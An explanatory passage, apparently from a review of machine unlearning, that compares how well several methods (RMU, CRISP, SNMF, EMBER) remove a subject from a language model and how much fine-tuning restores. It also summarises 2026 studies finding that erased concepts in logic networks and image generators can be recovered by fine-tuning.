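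| Removal method | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Multiple choice after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 67.1 | – |
| RMU | 22.8 | 4.2 | 70 |
| RMU + EMBER | 22.2 | 8.1 | 47 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 4.8 | 76 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9 | 10.8 | 52 |
| SNMF + EMBER | 29.1 | 6.7 | 35 |

RMU trains the model to turn its internal vectors for the subject into random ones, while CRISP and SNMF suppress features linked to the subject. EMBER, the paper's own method, also removes such features from the token embeddings, the vectors the model starts with for each word fragment.

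After CRISP, the model could rarely produce an answer but still identified correct answers more often than chance. RMU appeared to remove the knowledge completely on both tests, yet a little fine-tuning restored most of the lost accuracy. The fine-tuning paragraphs may have retaught some answers, but the model treated with SNMF and EMBER reached only 35%, so much of the knowledge RMU suppressed had probably remained in the weights. SNMF and EMBER removed knowledge more durably but also did more damage, lowering accuracy on neighbouring subjects from 92% to 76%.

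Fine-tuning can restore an erased concept even when the training data is unrelated to it. In networks that learn logical clauses, *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that training on unrelated clauses could bring back an erased one. This training changed the weights in a direction almost parallel to the change made by the erasure, which suggests that it largely reversed the erasure. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) reports the same fragility in image generators and proposes controlling which attention heads absorb the erasure, so that later fine-tuning is less likely to undo it.
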